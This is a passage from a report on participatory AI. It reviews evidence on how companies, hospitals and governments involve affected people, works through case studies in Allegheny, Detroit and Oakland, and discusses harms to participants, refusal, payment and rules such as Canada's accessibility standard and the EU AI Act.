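| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the atlas's entry rules. Mushkani included only projects with documented influence over decisions, which ruled out ordinary user testing and projects known only from vague press releases.

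Suppose 100 teams describe their work as participatory. Eighty only ask people to comment on an interface, and 20 let people help define the problem. A review of all 100 would give a figure of 20 per cent for involvement in defining the problem, but the atlas would give 100 per cent if its rules excluded the other 80.

The two collections also contain different kinds of project. The atlas concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work, and communities led 39 of its projects. A community that starts a project has nearly always helped to define the problem. Delgado and colleagues studied research papers, and most of the projects in them began with a research team's idea.

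Inclusion in the atlas still doesn't show that anyone's input changed anything, because a project qualifies if people *can* influence a decision. Mushkani also kept some borderline cases, such as systems with documented oversight listed in a city's public register of algorithms, and marked 24 of the 131 records as needing further review. He warns that the atlas is not a census. He searched mainly in English and German, and half the projects are in North America or Europe.

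However, the two collections have similar figures for participation in building the model. Participants could help shape it in 10 per cent of the research projects, while the atlas records participation in model development in 7 per cent of projects and in training in 12 per cent. Since the collections differ so much in other ways, this similarity is fairly good evidence that participants rarely influence the model directly. They more often affect it through data collection (28 per cent).

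### What happens inside companies

Neither collection has much on commercial products, because companies publish little about how they involve people. For *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. The researchers had picked many of the interviewees for their interest in participation, but when asked which methods they had used, the interviewees mostly listed methods they had heard of rather than used.

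The method they mentioned most was consulting people outside the company, generally subject experts rather than members of the public. In one project, members of the public discussed the possible benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the company did not find the exercise useful. Product teams found it easier to get clear feedback because they could ask people about a particular product.

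Participation was expensive, and often nobody in the company was responsible for it. One interviewee recalled a project whose staff were told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Groves and colleagues conclude that participants had no power over decisions and that their involvement had little lasting effect on the companies. They acknowledge that labs may have used methods the interviewees didn't know about. Some companies also have reason to keep successful projects quiet because they regard their methods as intellectual property.

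In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read guidance on responsible AI from 29 organisations, including governments and charities. Of these, 26 recommended involving people to shift decision-making power towards them. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten. Only 11 per cent of those surveyed said they involved people to give them power over a system that affected them, while 58 per cent wanted to understand people's needs.

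| Group | Practitioners who said their system affected this group | Practitioners who involved this group |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

About two thirds of the systems known to affect non-users were built without involving them, even assuming that every practitioner who involved non-users was building such a system. On the same assumption, about six in seven of the systems known to affect the general public were built without involving the public. Practitioners were no more likely to involve either group when they expected their system to affect it.

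The most common methods were prototype testing and usability testing. Both happen late in a project, after the company has decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives with its users or other people it affected. Nearly all said management or a client had set the objectives, and only three used outside input to check whether those objectives made sense.

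Raising a problem did not guarantee the company would fix it. One interviewee found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but managers cared only about the company's reputation. The interviewee summed up their attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". Nearly half the interviewees said the hard part was persuading colleagues to act on what they had learned.

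The survey is limited because it relied partly on people's own descriptions of their experience. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 practitioners through a paid research platform that couldn't search for AI practitioners directly. The ten interviewees were volunteers who seemed to care more than most about involving people, so their lack of shared objectives is more striking.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, reports that companies have started to involve users more. Before 2022, researchers found little evidence that companies involved users in work on responsible AI. Studies since 2023 describe users testing and auditing products, and helping with red teaming. Some companies also keep databases of failures that users report. But companies usually involve users once the main features are final,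 and users often deal with customer service or user-experience staff instead of the people building the system.

A bank customer who stutters therefore has a better chance than before of reporting that a voice menu cuts them off, but probably still has no say in whether the bank installs one. Companies also find it hard to recruit people from marginalised groups, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data.

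Deng and colleagues found that companies put more effort into responsible AI when customers asked for it or the law required it. For instance, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers demanded more transparency. This favours customers with money to spend. A bank that spends a million pounds on voice software can demand a longer pause, but the few bank customers who need that pause have to persuade the bank first.

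### Hospitals and government departments

Clinical staff seem to have more influence over AI than most participants do. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of software that helps staff diagnose and treat patients. Staff mainly helped decide what the software should do, fit it into their working day and design screens that explained its advice. In several projects they also influenced which data developers used and how they labelled it.

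One likely reason is that developers can't interpret medical records without healthcare staff. Doctors took part in nearly all the studies and nurses in many, but other professions only occasionally. The studies rarely discussed fairness or bias. Rambach and colleagues looked only at staff involvement, so their review can't show whether patients would have had as much influence or raised fairness more often.

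Patients have changed the direction of some projects. *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* mentions a community that helped redevelop a flawed algorithm for kidney transplants, with patients influencing how it handled moral trade-offs. In a project on severe mental illness, patients and members of the public led the researchers to focus on AI that can explain its results. These cases show that such changes are possible, though successful projects are more likely to be written up.

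Government officials may avoid participation because they fear what it will expose. For Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), a researcher interviewed eight British civil servants and participation specialists about decisions on data and technology in education and justice. The interviewees first completed a fictional story, which let them speak more freely about their colleagues. Most described a culture in which civil servants were afraid to open their work to the public and the media.

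They also said that participation needs realistic budgets and support from senior staff. Connected by Data recommends independent evaluations to find out which methods work best. All eight interviewees had worked on public participation in central government, so they could explain the obstacles well, but eight people are too few to show how often departments act on what the public tells them.

### Three American cases

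Researchers can use public records to compare what residents wanted with what officials recorded and did. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined 22 documents about three American systems, including contracts, policies, evaluations and meeting records. They argue that public bodies record the comments that fit categories set in advance and lose those that question whether a system should exist. They call this the "legibility trap". For example, a form with fields for the number of meetings held and the software's accuracy has no place for the objection that the agency is predicting the wrong thing.

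#### Allegheny County's child-welfare score

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using software to score families when somebody called its hotline to report possible child maltreatment. The software uses data the county already holds to estimate the risk to the child. In research by Brown and colleagues (2019), affected families objected to treating poverty as a sign that parents are a danger to their children.

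The county wrote that community engagement had been "a priority" and mentioned six meetings about the project. The outside groups it listed included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document in which affected families appeared as participants. At the community meetings, people discussed whether the software would collect new data, and presenters explained that it would not.

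An ethical review commissioned for the project concluded that it was hard to think of an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool available. This conclusion assumes that the county should be predicting maltreatment from these data. None of the official documents shows that anyone considered the families' objection, even to reject it.

County staff, however, did change the software's effects. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children in the share of reports selected for investigation. Staff reduced the disparity to 9 per cent by looking at each case as a whole and allowing for the software's limitations. They could do this because, unlike the families, they had the authority to depart from the score.

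#### Detroit's police cameras

In 2017, Detroit's police department signed a contract to add facial recognition to Project Green Light, its camera programme, without asking the public or the city council. By 2020, a coalition of civil rights groups was pressing the council to end the use of facial recognition. Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it.

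The council extended the contract. James Tate, a council member, explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted the police to have every tool available. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council had turned a criticism of racial injustice into one more preference to weigh against others.

The council may have understood Petty's argument and disagreed with it, rather than ignoring it. But Tate's explanation did not address the claim that the technology was biased. That claim mattered to victims of crime too, because a tool that identifies the wrong person does not help them.

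Residents campaigned outside the official process for years, which left Petty "beyond exhausted", and in 2021 they got the council to pass a law that requires a public hearing and a vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology. The law has an exception for "exigent circumstances", and the police decide what these are. Pandey and Saxena treat the exception as another example of the trap. That seems too pessimistic, since the police had signed the 2017 contract with no hearing or vote.

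Their analysis may also miss smaller concessions. The 22 documents include a draft and a final version of the police department's 2019 facial recognition policy, but Pandey and Saxena do not report what changed between them.

#### Oakland's surveillance ordinance

Residents of Oakland, California, organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port. In 2016 the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission, and it later passed an ordinance covering all new surveillance technology. The council can approve a purchase only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights are protected.

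Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that made Oakland different. The power to refuse a technology was in the law before any consultation began, the commission was independent of the police, city departments had to justify the technology they wanted to buy, and they had to report on it every year. Oakland's police needed permission first, whereas Detroit's campaigners had to persuade the council to stop a technology the police already had.

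The commission only advises, so elected politicians still make the final decision. Its nine members were volunteers with no full-time staff. In 2021, campaigners sued the city, claiming that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had asked for. A budget for staff, like the one Philadelphia's residents won in the 1960s, would have helped Oakland's volunteers check what the police told them.

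| Place | What residents wanted | What officials recorded | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | An end to treating poverty as a sign of risk | Meetings with staff and outside organisations, and questions about data | No documented change in response to families |
| Detroit | An end to facial recognition | Opposition, followed by a vote to extend the contract | A later law requiring hearings and votes, with an exception the police control |
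| Oakland | Control over surveillance technology | Reviews and annual reports | Council approval, after independent review, became compulsory |

The comparison is good evidence that Oakland's residents had a stronger position, but weaker evidence that this changed which technology the city used. Pandey and Saxena report no purchase that the council refused or altered because of the commission's advice. A police department might also drop a plan because it expects the plan to be rejected, and the records might not show that decision.

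Three cases can't show which of the four conditions mattered most. Oakland's ordinance also has an exception for exigent circumstances, so having one can't explain why Oakland did better than Detroit. All three places are in the United States and had organised campaigners or researchers who recorded residents' views. Where nobody does this, it would be even harder to know what officials left out.

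Pandey and Saxena say that a single counterexample would refute their argument: a public AI system over which a well-run design process gave a community real control without any outside legal power. They found none in the research they reviewed. This is a demanding test, because officials can act on good advice without giving up control, as Denver's planners did when they created credit institutions for poor residents. Legal power matters most when officials don't want to act.

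### Systems built with and without participants

A change that participants ask for may make a system better or worse. To find out which, researchers would have to compare a system built with participants to a similar one built without them. Such comparisons are extremely rare in AI. No published study appears to have tested two versions of the same AI system built by separate teams, one working with marginalised people and the other without them.

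The closest evidence comes from Collective Constitutional AI, in which the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's. The result suggests that public input can improve a model, but the participants were a broad sample of Americans, so the study doesn't show what a marginalised group would have achieved.

Other projects lack the necessary comparison. Mushkani and colleagues cite WeBuildAI, the food charity's algorithm, as a case in which repeated involvement shaped the result, but its designers never compared it with one that engineers built alone.

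Health researchers have studied the question for longer, though mostly outside AI. *The effects of co-designed physical activity interventions in older adults* reviewed eight studies, but only two had data that could be combined. Among the 433 participants in those two studies, co-designed exercise programmes increased activity by an estimated 0.28 standard deviations. The plausible range ran from a slight decrease (−0.13) to a fairly large increase (0.69), so the programmes may have had no effect. After six months the estimate was 0.20, with a wider range.

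Even a clear increase in activity would not have shown that co-design works. If the comparison group has no exercise programme, the other group may become more active simply because it was given one. To test co-design, the comparison group needs a similar programme that experts designed without participants.

Research on diet has the same problem. *Co-Design Practices in Diet and Nutrition Research* reports that 13 of the 14 studies that measured results found a significant benefit. But none of the studies tested whether participation had caused it, and researchers may have left failures unpublished. Studies more often reported good results when a programme's designers had assessed people's needs or let them test early versions. Better-funded teams might do both and also run better programmes, so the review calls for trials that vary how much people participate.

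Participation can also make a project worse. *Optimizing Participant Engagement in Cyberhealth Co-Design* describes two reviews with mixed results, in which some projects suffered from misunderstandings, conflicts between users and developers, inflated expectations and poorer data. It adds that researchers have seldom tested co-design in digital health.

More reviews of the existing studies are unlikely to settle whether participation changes what is built. *An umbrella review on how digital health intervention co-design is conducted* assessed 21 earlier reviews and rated them all critically low in quality. Fewer than half reported how often people took part and in which activities. Participants generally described co-design as a positive experience, but they could have enjoyed it without affecting the product.

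Cost helps to explain why there are so few trials. Suppose researchers randomly assigned software teams to work with or without participants, and the true benefit was 0.28 standard deviations, the estimate from the exercise programmes. They would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Even if the benefit were 0.8 standard deviations, they would need about 25 teams in each group, and few organisations could pay 50 teams to build the same speech recogniser.

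Developers could run a much cheaper test on a single product. Before its first workshop, a team could save the version it would otherwise have released, then record each change participants ask for and whether it makes that change. Later it could test both versions on new users, including people who stutter, without telling them which version they have. The team would need to spend as much time improving the first version without participants, since otherwise the second might be better only because of the extra work. This would still test only one team and one product, but it would show which requests the team acted on and whether those changes helped.

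## When does taking part harm the participants?

People who take part in an AI project give up time and often personal information, whether or not they influence the system. A successful project can also harm them if somebody uses the finished system against them. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and argue that developers often overlook participation as work.

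### Work, consultation and justice

People participate as workers when they supply or correct the data a system learns from, even if they don't know it. Photographers and crowdworkers did this for ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures that developers use to train and test image recognition. Internet users do it when they sort photos to prove they are human, and drivers do it when Google Maps predicts traffic from their phones' movements.

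Sloane and colleagues call this participation, even though solving a picture puzzle gives nobody any influence over the system, to draw attention to what developers owe these people. Developers should ask for their consent, let them opt out, and compensate those who agree. This argument is more convincing for somebody who spends an evening recording their speech than for a driver whose phone sends data without any effort from them.

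In consultation, designers involve people briefly, for instance in a workshop. Companies may avoid longer partnerships because of the cost or to protect their intellectual property. Some cities require a workshop before they approve a building project, and developers can hold one without listening to the participants.

Participation as justice means a long partnership that deals with the causes of harm and gives people ways to seek redress. Sloane and colleagues also include resistance, such as the campaign by tenants of Atlantic Towers in Brooklyn against their landlord's plan for facial recognition. They doubt that companies can do this work, because companies profit from extracting data. That seems too sweeping. A company could sign a contract that gives a community a veto, though few have much reason to.

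The same person can participate in all these ways. Somebody who stutters might record phrases for a company, comment on its app at a workshop, and later campaign for a legal right to speak to a human at the bank.

### How participation-washing happens

Participation-washing means presenting a project as participatory when participants had little or no influence on it. Sloane and colleagues point to earlier examples in international development and urban planning. Development agencies used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes, and planning consultations have often made unjust plans look legitimate.

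Taking part can harm participants even when nobody is dishonest. Suppose a bank signs a contract for a voice menu and then invites twelve customers who stutter to a workshop to discuss it. The researcher running the workshop sincerely wants to help, but the contract already fixes how long the menu waits for an answer. The bank's press office, unaware of the contract, announces that the bank developed the menu with people who stutter. Customers who later complain that the pause is too short will hear that people like them approved it, so the workshop leaves them worse off than if it had never happened.

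Gautam describes participation of this kind as a way to make people acquiesce in AI. Participants can also agree to more than they realise if they discuss only general values. For example, patients might agree that a hospital's AI should be attentive and keep them safe without knowing that the system would have to film them all day.

### Unpaid work

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a study of bias in speech recognition, reports that 75.5 per cent of participants were willing to give voice samples to improve the technology, although it had harmed them. These people already have to repeat themselves, monitor their speech or switch to another way of speaking whenever they use it, and recording samples would add to that work.

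Project Euphonia's participants each spent four to seven hours recording phrases. At a wage of £12 an hour, a company that did not pay 1,000 people for that much work would save between £48,000 and £84,000.

The participants' willingness doesn't make this fair. Many recognised that their recordings were work that deserved something in return, and *This Wasn't Made for Me* calls for payment, shared decisions and accountability for the original harm. But unpaid work isn't always exploitation. Volunteers may be happy to build a translation system for free if their own community can use and change it, whereas volunteers for a company may later have to pay for the product they improved.

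### Asking the same people again

A small community is likely to get more requests per person than a large one. Suppose 50 teams each want to involve 20 people who stutter, and they all recruit through support groups with 500 active members in total. To fill the 1,000 places, each member would have to take part twice on average. If the teams wanted 1,000 users of any kind, they could choose from millions.

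AI teams risk questioning the same people repeatedly because researchers rely heavily on people and organisations they already know, though no published study appears to have counted how often this happens. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025), about a project that collected data on dishes from around the world, cites earlier research on the "epistemic burden" that communities take on when they have to produce data about their own lives. It recommends using mediators to support participants, but mediators from the same community may take on the burden themselves.

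Frequent contact can be welcome. In the Dutch healthcare study, a participant told the municipality's policy workers to "come to us more often to talk". Repeatedly explaining the same problem to new teams and never hearing what came of it may tire people more than the contact itself.

*Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) reviewed 26 articles on participatory AI and social justice. One warned that involving a whole community could bring stress and "an unfair amount of extra workload". Lupetti and colleagues add that many communities already face discrimination and poverty, and that design workshops can marginalise people further if they suit only those used to such events.

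The work is also hard on researchers. It takes a lot of time and emotional effort, and they often cannot continue when their funding runs out or their circumstances change. Some of the closest partnerships in the review depended on researchers' own life experience. For example, one researcher who studied software for managing service workers had spent two years as a barista. A university can't require its staff to have such experience, and researchers who belong to the community may find it harder to stop working at the end of the day.

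When researchers leave, the community may lose its only contact with the institution. Lupetti and colleagues compare some projects to companies that support a pride parade but do nothing for the rest of the year. They recommend larger alliances, such as a project on Detroit's economic future whose team included academics, community leaders and activists. An alliance can survive the loss of one researcher, but its members need a lot of time to agree on goals.

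The review identifies these burdens but does not measure them. Its evidence also comes mainly from rich countries. Researchers in the United States wrote 17 of the 26 articles, and only one involved an institution in the Global South.

### Retelling painful experiences

Projects that start from people's experiences of a failing system often ask them to relive those experiences. In the Dutch sessions, women described racist remarks and doctors who had sent them away. One participant called it "nice to hear everything, well, not nice", and the groups found some solidarity in their similar experiences.

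The session leader, a woman of colour who also relied on healthcare services, discussed privacy and personal boundaries before recording. Participants could call off the meeting with the policy workers, who joined only after the group had prepared without them. The opening question also gave people some protection because it let them choose what to talk about, unlike a form that asks for their worst experience with a doctor.

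*AI From the Margins* reports no measure of distress during or after the sessions, so it can't show whether talking about these events helped or hurt participants. A team can avoid unnecessary retelling by reading earlier interviews and complaints first. If hundreds of customers have already described how a voice menu cut them off, the team can ask participants to help fix the problem rather than describe it again.

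Testing AI can expose people to new abuse as well as bring back painful memories. According to Dalal and colleagues, many participatory projects show people demeaning or psychologically harmful content that AI has generated about their own group. They warn against using communities mainly for red teaming, which leaves the developer in control of the system.

### When a payment costs people money

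Paying participants can leave them poorer if they receive welfare benefits. In the Netherlands, earning more than a certain amount affects benefits such as sickness pay. *AI From the Margins* made sure that its payments did not affect participants' benefits.

In a hypothetical case, somebody earns €80 a month and will lose a €300 monthly benefit if they earn more than €200. A study pays them €50 for each of four sessions in one month. Their earnings rise to €280, so they lose the benefit and are €100 worse off. The study could keep them at the limit by paying €30 a session, but if the four sessions take 12 to 16 hours in total, that is only €7.50 to €10 an hour. Spreading the original €200 over two months would avoid both problems, provided the rules count income when it is paid.

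No AI project appears to have published a case of a participant losing benefits because they were paid for taking part. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a benefits office may take months to act, and by then the researchers may have gone. Teams therefore need to find out the rules before they offer any money. They can also let participants choose how and when to receive it, since participants may know the rules better than the university's finance office.

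### People who need to stay unidentified

Better representation can be dangerous for people who depend on others not recognising them. Dalal and colleagues describe queer scholars who noticed that voice-cloning software imitated gay speakers less well than other speakers. The scholars decided against collecting more recordings of gay people to fix this, because others could use a better system to mock gay people, appropriate their voices or put them under surveillance.

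In this case people avoided a harm, but avoiding it involved a sacrifice. A gay man who is losing his voice to an illness might badly want a synthetic voice that sounds like him, and the scholars could not decide for him whether that was worth the risk.

People can also give away their identity just by taking part. Suppose that in a town of 50,000, one person in 200 is transgender, one in eight is in their fifties and one in 50 uses a wheelchair. If these characteristics are unrelated, the expected number of people with all three is 50,000 / (200 × 8 × 50), or about 0.6. A report that quotes "a transgender wheelchair user in her fifties" would probably identify her to her neighbours, even without naming her.

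Teams that follow the advice to consider race, gender, disability and class together need participants with particular combinations of these characteristics, and those participants are the easiest to identify. A team can recruit by these characteristics without publishing them beside each quotation, but readers will then find it harder to judge whose experience the quotation reflects.

### Face scans for five dollars

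In October 2019 the New York *Daily News* reported that contractors were collecting face scans for Google in several American cities. They offered people a $5 Starbucks gift card to play with a phone, which made a 3D scan of their face. According to Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (2019), managers allegedly set daily quotas, told contractors to prioritise people with dark skin, and encouraged them to call the task a "selfie game". Students who took part did not recall hearing Google's name.

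The contractors were also allegedly told to approach homeless people, who seemed likely to want the card and unlikely to ask questions, and in Los Angeles to mention a California law that let people exchange the card for cash. Kahn (2019), in *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?*, adds that people signed legal disclaimers giving away the right to use their faces, and that many later said they had not known this.

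The reports differ on who gave the orders. Kahn writes that some workers blamed Google's managers. But The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* cites a source who said no Google manager was present when Randstad, the recruitment firm that employed the contractors, sent them to find black homeless people in Atlanta. DiversityInc points out that most of the key sources were anonymous. Google suspended the project, began an investigation and said the alleged deception would have broken its rules.

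Google reasonably wanted the face unlock on its new Pixel phone to work for everyone. Earlier systems had often failed on dark skin because their training data included too few dark-skinned people. But wanting to help a group does not excuse deceiving its members. The deception was arguably a bigger problem than the low pay. If a scan took ten minutes, $5 would work out to $30 an hour, but people could not judge whether that was a good deal because they did not know what they were selling.

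Leaving participants out altogether is no better. Kahn describes how IBM, which also wanted more diverse data, collected a million faces from Flickr and other websites without asking anyone in the pictures.

### When better data can be used against a group

The scans were for unlocking phones, and none of these reports shows that the police used them. The wider worry is that such data can also improve surveillance. Djanegara, in *How do we want to be recognized?*, asks whether researchers should collect more data about people already under heavy surveillance, in order to build tools that could be used to watch them even more closely. She borrows the term "predatory inclusion" from Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor, who uses it for supposedly inclusive programmes that do marginalised people more harm than good.

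Hassein (2017), in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, argues that black people may gain some temporary protection if the software cannot recognise them properly. That depends on how the software fails. If it doesn't detect a face, the person escapes surveillance, but if it matches the face to somebody else, the police may arrest an innocent person. Djanegara notes that false matches have already led to wrongful arrests of black men. Better data could reduce both kinds of failure, so staying out of the dataset could also preserve the risk of false matches.

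More accurate software can lead to more wrongful arrests if the police use it more. Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches a year and 5 per cent produce a false match, for a total of 50. If better data cuts the rate to 1 per cent and the force responds by running 10,000 searches a year, there will be 100 false matches. A group that contributes its data to the police's software therefore needs some control over how the police use the software, which is what Detroit's campaigners were trying to get.

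### Who gains from a better model?

A more accurate model may not help the people who improved it. Dalal and colleagues explain why with their invented case of the company that pays Vietnamese people once to help improve its image generator. One of them is Thuy, an activist for the preservation of Vietnamese culture, who labels photographs of artefacts. Even if the pictures improve, she faces several barriers:

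- **Money.** The company can charge for the improved generator, so Thuy and her neighbours may have to buy back the results of her work.
- **Access.** People without a reliable internet connection, or with a disability that the interface doesn't accommodate, may be unable to use it.
- **Politics.** If an advertising agency uses the generator, millions of people may see accurate pictures of Vietnamese life, but seeing them won't necessarily raise anyone's income or give them political influence.

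People can also use better pictures to impersonate others, spread false information or depict violence, and Thuy would have to rely on the company to prevent this. Dalal and colleagues add that developers do not always know whether a community's contributions will improve the model.

Suppose the model has a 50 per cent chance of improving, half of the participants can afford it, and half of those can use the interface. On average, one participant in eight would then benefit as a user. A company that told all the participants they would be better off would mislead most of them.

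Dalal and colleagues' argument is speculative, because they draw on their own experience of working with communities and give no evidence of how often these barriers occur. It also applies less well to tools that participants already need. A speech recogniser that understands its user can be useful immediately, even if it doesn't change how society treats people with speech impairments. The researchers still support involving marginalised communities but want developers to be honest about who is likely to gain.

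### Refusal

People can refuse to give their data, refuse to use a system, or decide that nobody should build it. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), a study of an AI tool that helps small businesses write plans, found the first two kinds of refusal. Only 30 of the tool's 48 users agreed to let the researchers collect their data, and some people chose not to use AI for particular tasks. If the developer had required users to share their data, the other 18 might have gone without the tool or agreed under pressure.

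*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) extends the right of refusal to whole communities. The United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights recognises Indigenous peoples' right to maintain, protect and develop their cultures, including future technologies. The paper concludes from this that they should be involved in any collection of their language, and that developers should respect communities that don't want their language digitised. So the Māori speakers' control over their recordings matters even to people who would have chosen differently.

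Refusal is a useful result because the developer learns that a system's expected harms outweigh its benefits for the people concerned. But a project can produce this result only if its organisers can accept it. A researcher whose grant pays for a working prototype has a strong reason to hear "no" as "not in this form". Funders could help by agreeing in advance to pay for the whole project even if participants reject the system.

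One person's refusal rarely stops anything, since a company can usually recruit somebody else. Collective refusal is more powerful. Djanegara describes how a coalition of black youth, sex workers, musicians and a Jewish activist group won a ban on facial recognition in New Orleans. Collective refusal also raises the question of who may refuse for everyone else, since the best-connected members of a community may have the least to lose from going without a system.

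### When staying out does more harm

The main argument against refusal is that a group missing from the data will probably get a worse system. Adding impaired speech to Google's shared speech recogniser reduced errors at every level of impairment. People with the most severe impairments would not have had that improvement if nobody had agreed to record their voice. Some participants in *This Wasn't Made for Me* offered their voices after bad experiences, perhaps for similar reasons.

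Taking part makes more sense when the group's members will use the system for their own purposes, and when its mistakes hurt them more than its successes do. Refusal makes more sense when someone else will use the system on them, and when refusing can prevent or limit its use.

| System | What the group risks by taking part | What it risks by staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech recogniser for personal use | Unpaid work and loss of control over recordings | Continued errors | Take part, with pay and limits on use |
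| A voice menu that benefit claimants must use | Making the menu look legitimate | Loss of access to benefits | Take part, but demand a human alternative |
| Voice cloning that anyone can use | Mockery and impersonation | No good synthetic voice for those who want one | Refuse, unless the developer can restrict access |
| Facial recognition for the police | More effective surveillance | Continued false matches | Refuse, and campaign for legal limits |

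The last row holds only if the campaign has some chance of success. If the police will certainly use the software, a group that stays out may suffer the false matches without preventing any surveillance. The group might do better to insist on independent tests, which can show how often the software fails without giving the developer data to improve it.

The same recordings or scans can be used in several of these systems, and a person who agrees to help a phone recognise its owner has not agreed to help the police recognise a protester. Participants therefore also need to know what else a company may do with the data.

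### Pay, ownership, withdrawal and reporting back

According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), many projects need to pay for training, translation and facilitation as well as paying participants. However, Sloane and colleagues warn that some people are "relatively powerless to refuse" even a small reward. Raising the payment makes it fairer but even harder to refuse, so it does not solve the problem of consent. Fussell, in the article Route Fifty republished, adds that nobody has a good way to price a face, or to say whether companies should pay more for the faces they have neglected.

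Ownership can give people a continuing share of the benefits. Dalal and colleagues suggest royalties, and licences that restrict who may use a dataset and for what. Royalties may be small. If a product earns £10 million and 1 per cent is split equally among 10,000 contributors, each gets £10. The power to forbid a harmful use may be worth more to them, but a licence only works if somebody can detect violations and afford to go to court. Shared ownership also means meetings, accounts and disputes, which add work for people who may already have too much to do.

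Contributors have some bargaining power even without ownership, because a company that needs their data is worse off if they stop supplying it. Dalal and colleagues recommend that researchers explain this to participants. Withholding data works best for a small group that can organise. A homeless person offering a single face scan has almost no power over Google, but if 50 of the few hundred recorded speakers of a rare dialect left together, they could delay a product.

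A right to withdraw can be hard to carry out. A company can delete a recording from its files, but a model already trained on it will not change unless the company retrains or alters the model. That may be cheap for a personal speech recogniser and extremely expensive for a foundation model. Consent forms should therefore state the point after which withdrawing will no longer affect the model, so that people don't discover this after they have changed their minds. *The urban right to AI* also calls for rights to audit and revise systems, which would let people act on problems that appear only once the system is in use.

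Reporting back costs less than the other remedies. The researchers in the Dutch study promised participants results in an accessible form and a chance to comment as the method developed. A useful report tells people which of their requests the team carried out, which it rejected and why. Some developers credit participants as co-authors, which can help the participants' careers but would be a mistake for anyone who needs to stay anonymous. Reporting back doesn't let participants overturn a decision, but it gives them the information they need to complain about it or refuse the next invitation.

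## How can a team decide whom to involve, and when?

Existing guidance gives more detail on how to involve people than on when to involve them, but it contains most of what a team needs to choose between asking everyone, one group, one person or nobody.

### What guidance and law ask for

*Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025) is for companies that build or use AI. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners come from industry, civil society and universities, spent two years consulting experts to write it. In an interactive tool, a team states what kind of model it is building and why it wants to involve people, for example to collect data, look for risks or oversee a product after release. The tool then lists common problems and remedies. The advice is voluntary, and Partnership on AI describes the tool as an aid to brainstorming rather than a definitive guide.

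Partnership on AI also warns that participation can harm the people who take part and cannot fix an inherently harmful product. It says a representative sample is not the best choice for every purpose. It also says that communities could reject harmful technologies in an ideal world, but its advice is for companies that mostly don't give them this power.

Kawakami and colleagues produced the Situate AI Guidebook for public agencies. Mushkani describes it as a toolkit that helps several groups discuss a proposed system early, when an agency can still drop the idea. It is a research toolkit with no legal force.

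Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2, 2025) is a much more demanding national standard, developed by a committee that Treviranus chaired. To comply, an organisation must seek disabled people's input at every stage, from first considering a system to monitoring it in use. It must pay them fairly for testing and agree limits on risk with national disability organisations. If a system stops meeting the criteria for accessibility or equity, the organisation must switch it off until it has fixed the problem.

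The standard also adopts Treviranus's view that disabled people will remain outliers even in well-balanced data. It therefore lets them refuse an AI-assisted decision and choose an equally good alternative. This option makes sense even if better data reduces errors, because it protects the people the data still misses.

However, "must" here only means that an organisation can't otherwise claim to meet the standard. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce the standard. The standard covers disabled people, so a team working with migrants or tenants would have to borrow its rules.

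The European Union's AI Act is binding but requires less. Under Article 27, public bodies, companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They must list the groups it is likely to affect, the risks to each, and what they will do if harm occurs, then send the results to a regulator. Article 27 does not require them to consult those groups. Consultation is mentioned only in Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, under which organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups "where appropriate".

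Even this duty does not start until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (2026). The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems when it amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The privacy association IAPP reports in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the amendment also gave organisations more leeway on these assessments. The Commission is taking comments on the draft questionnaire until 15 January 2027.

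### Is there anything left to decide?

Before inviting anyone, a team can write down how participants' input would change its plans. If nothing they said would change those plans, the team should announce the decision instead of holding a workshop. Partnership on AI similarly advises companies to agree internally on what participants can and cannot change, and to tell participants this before they start.

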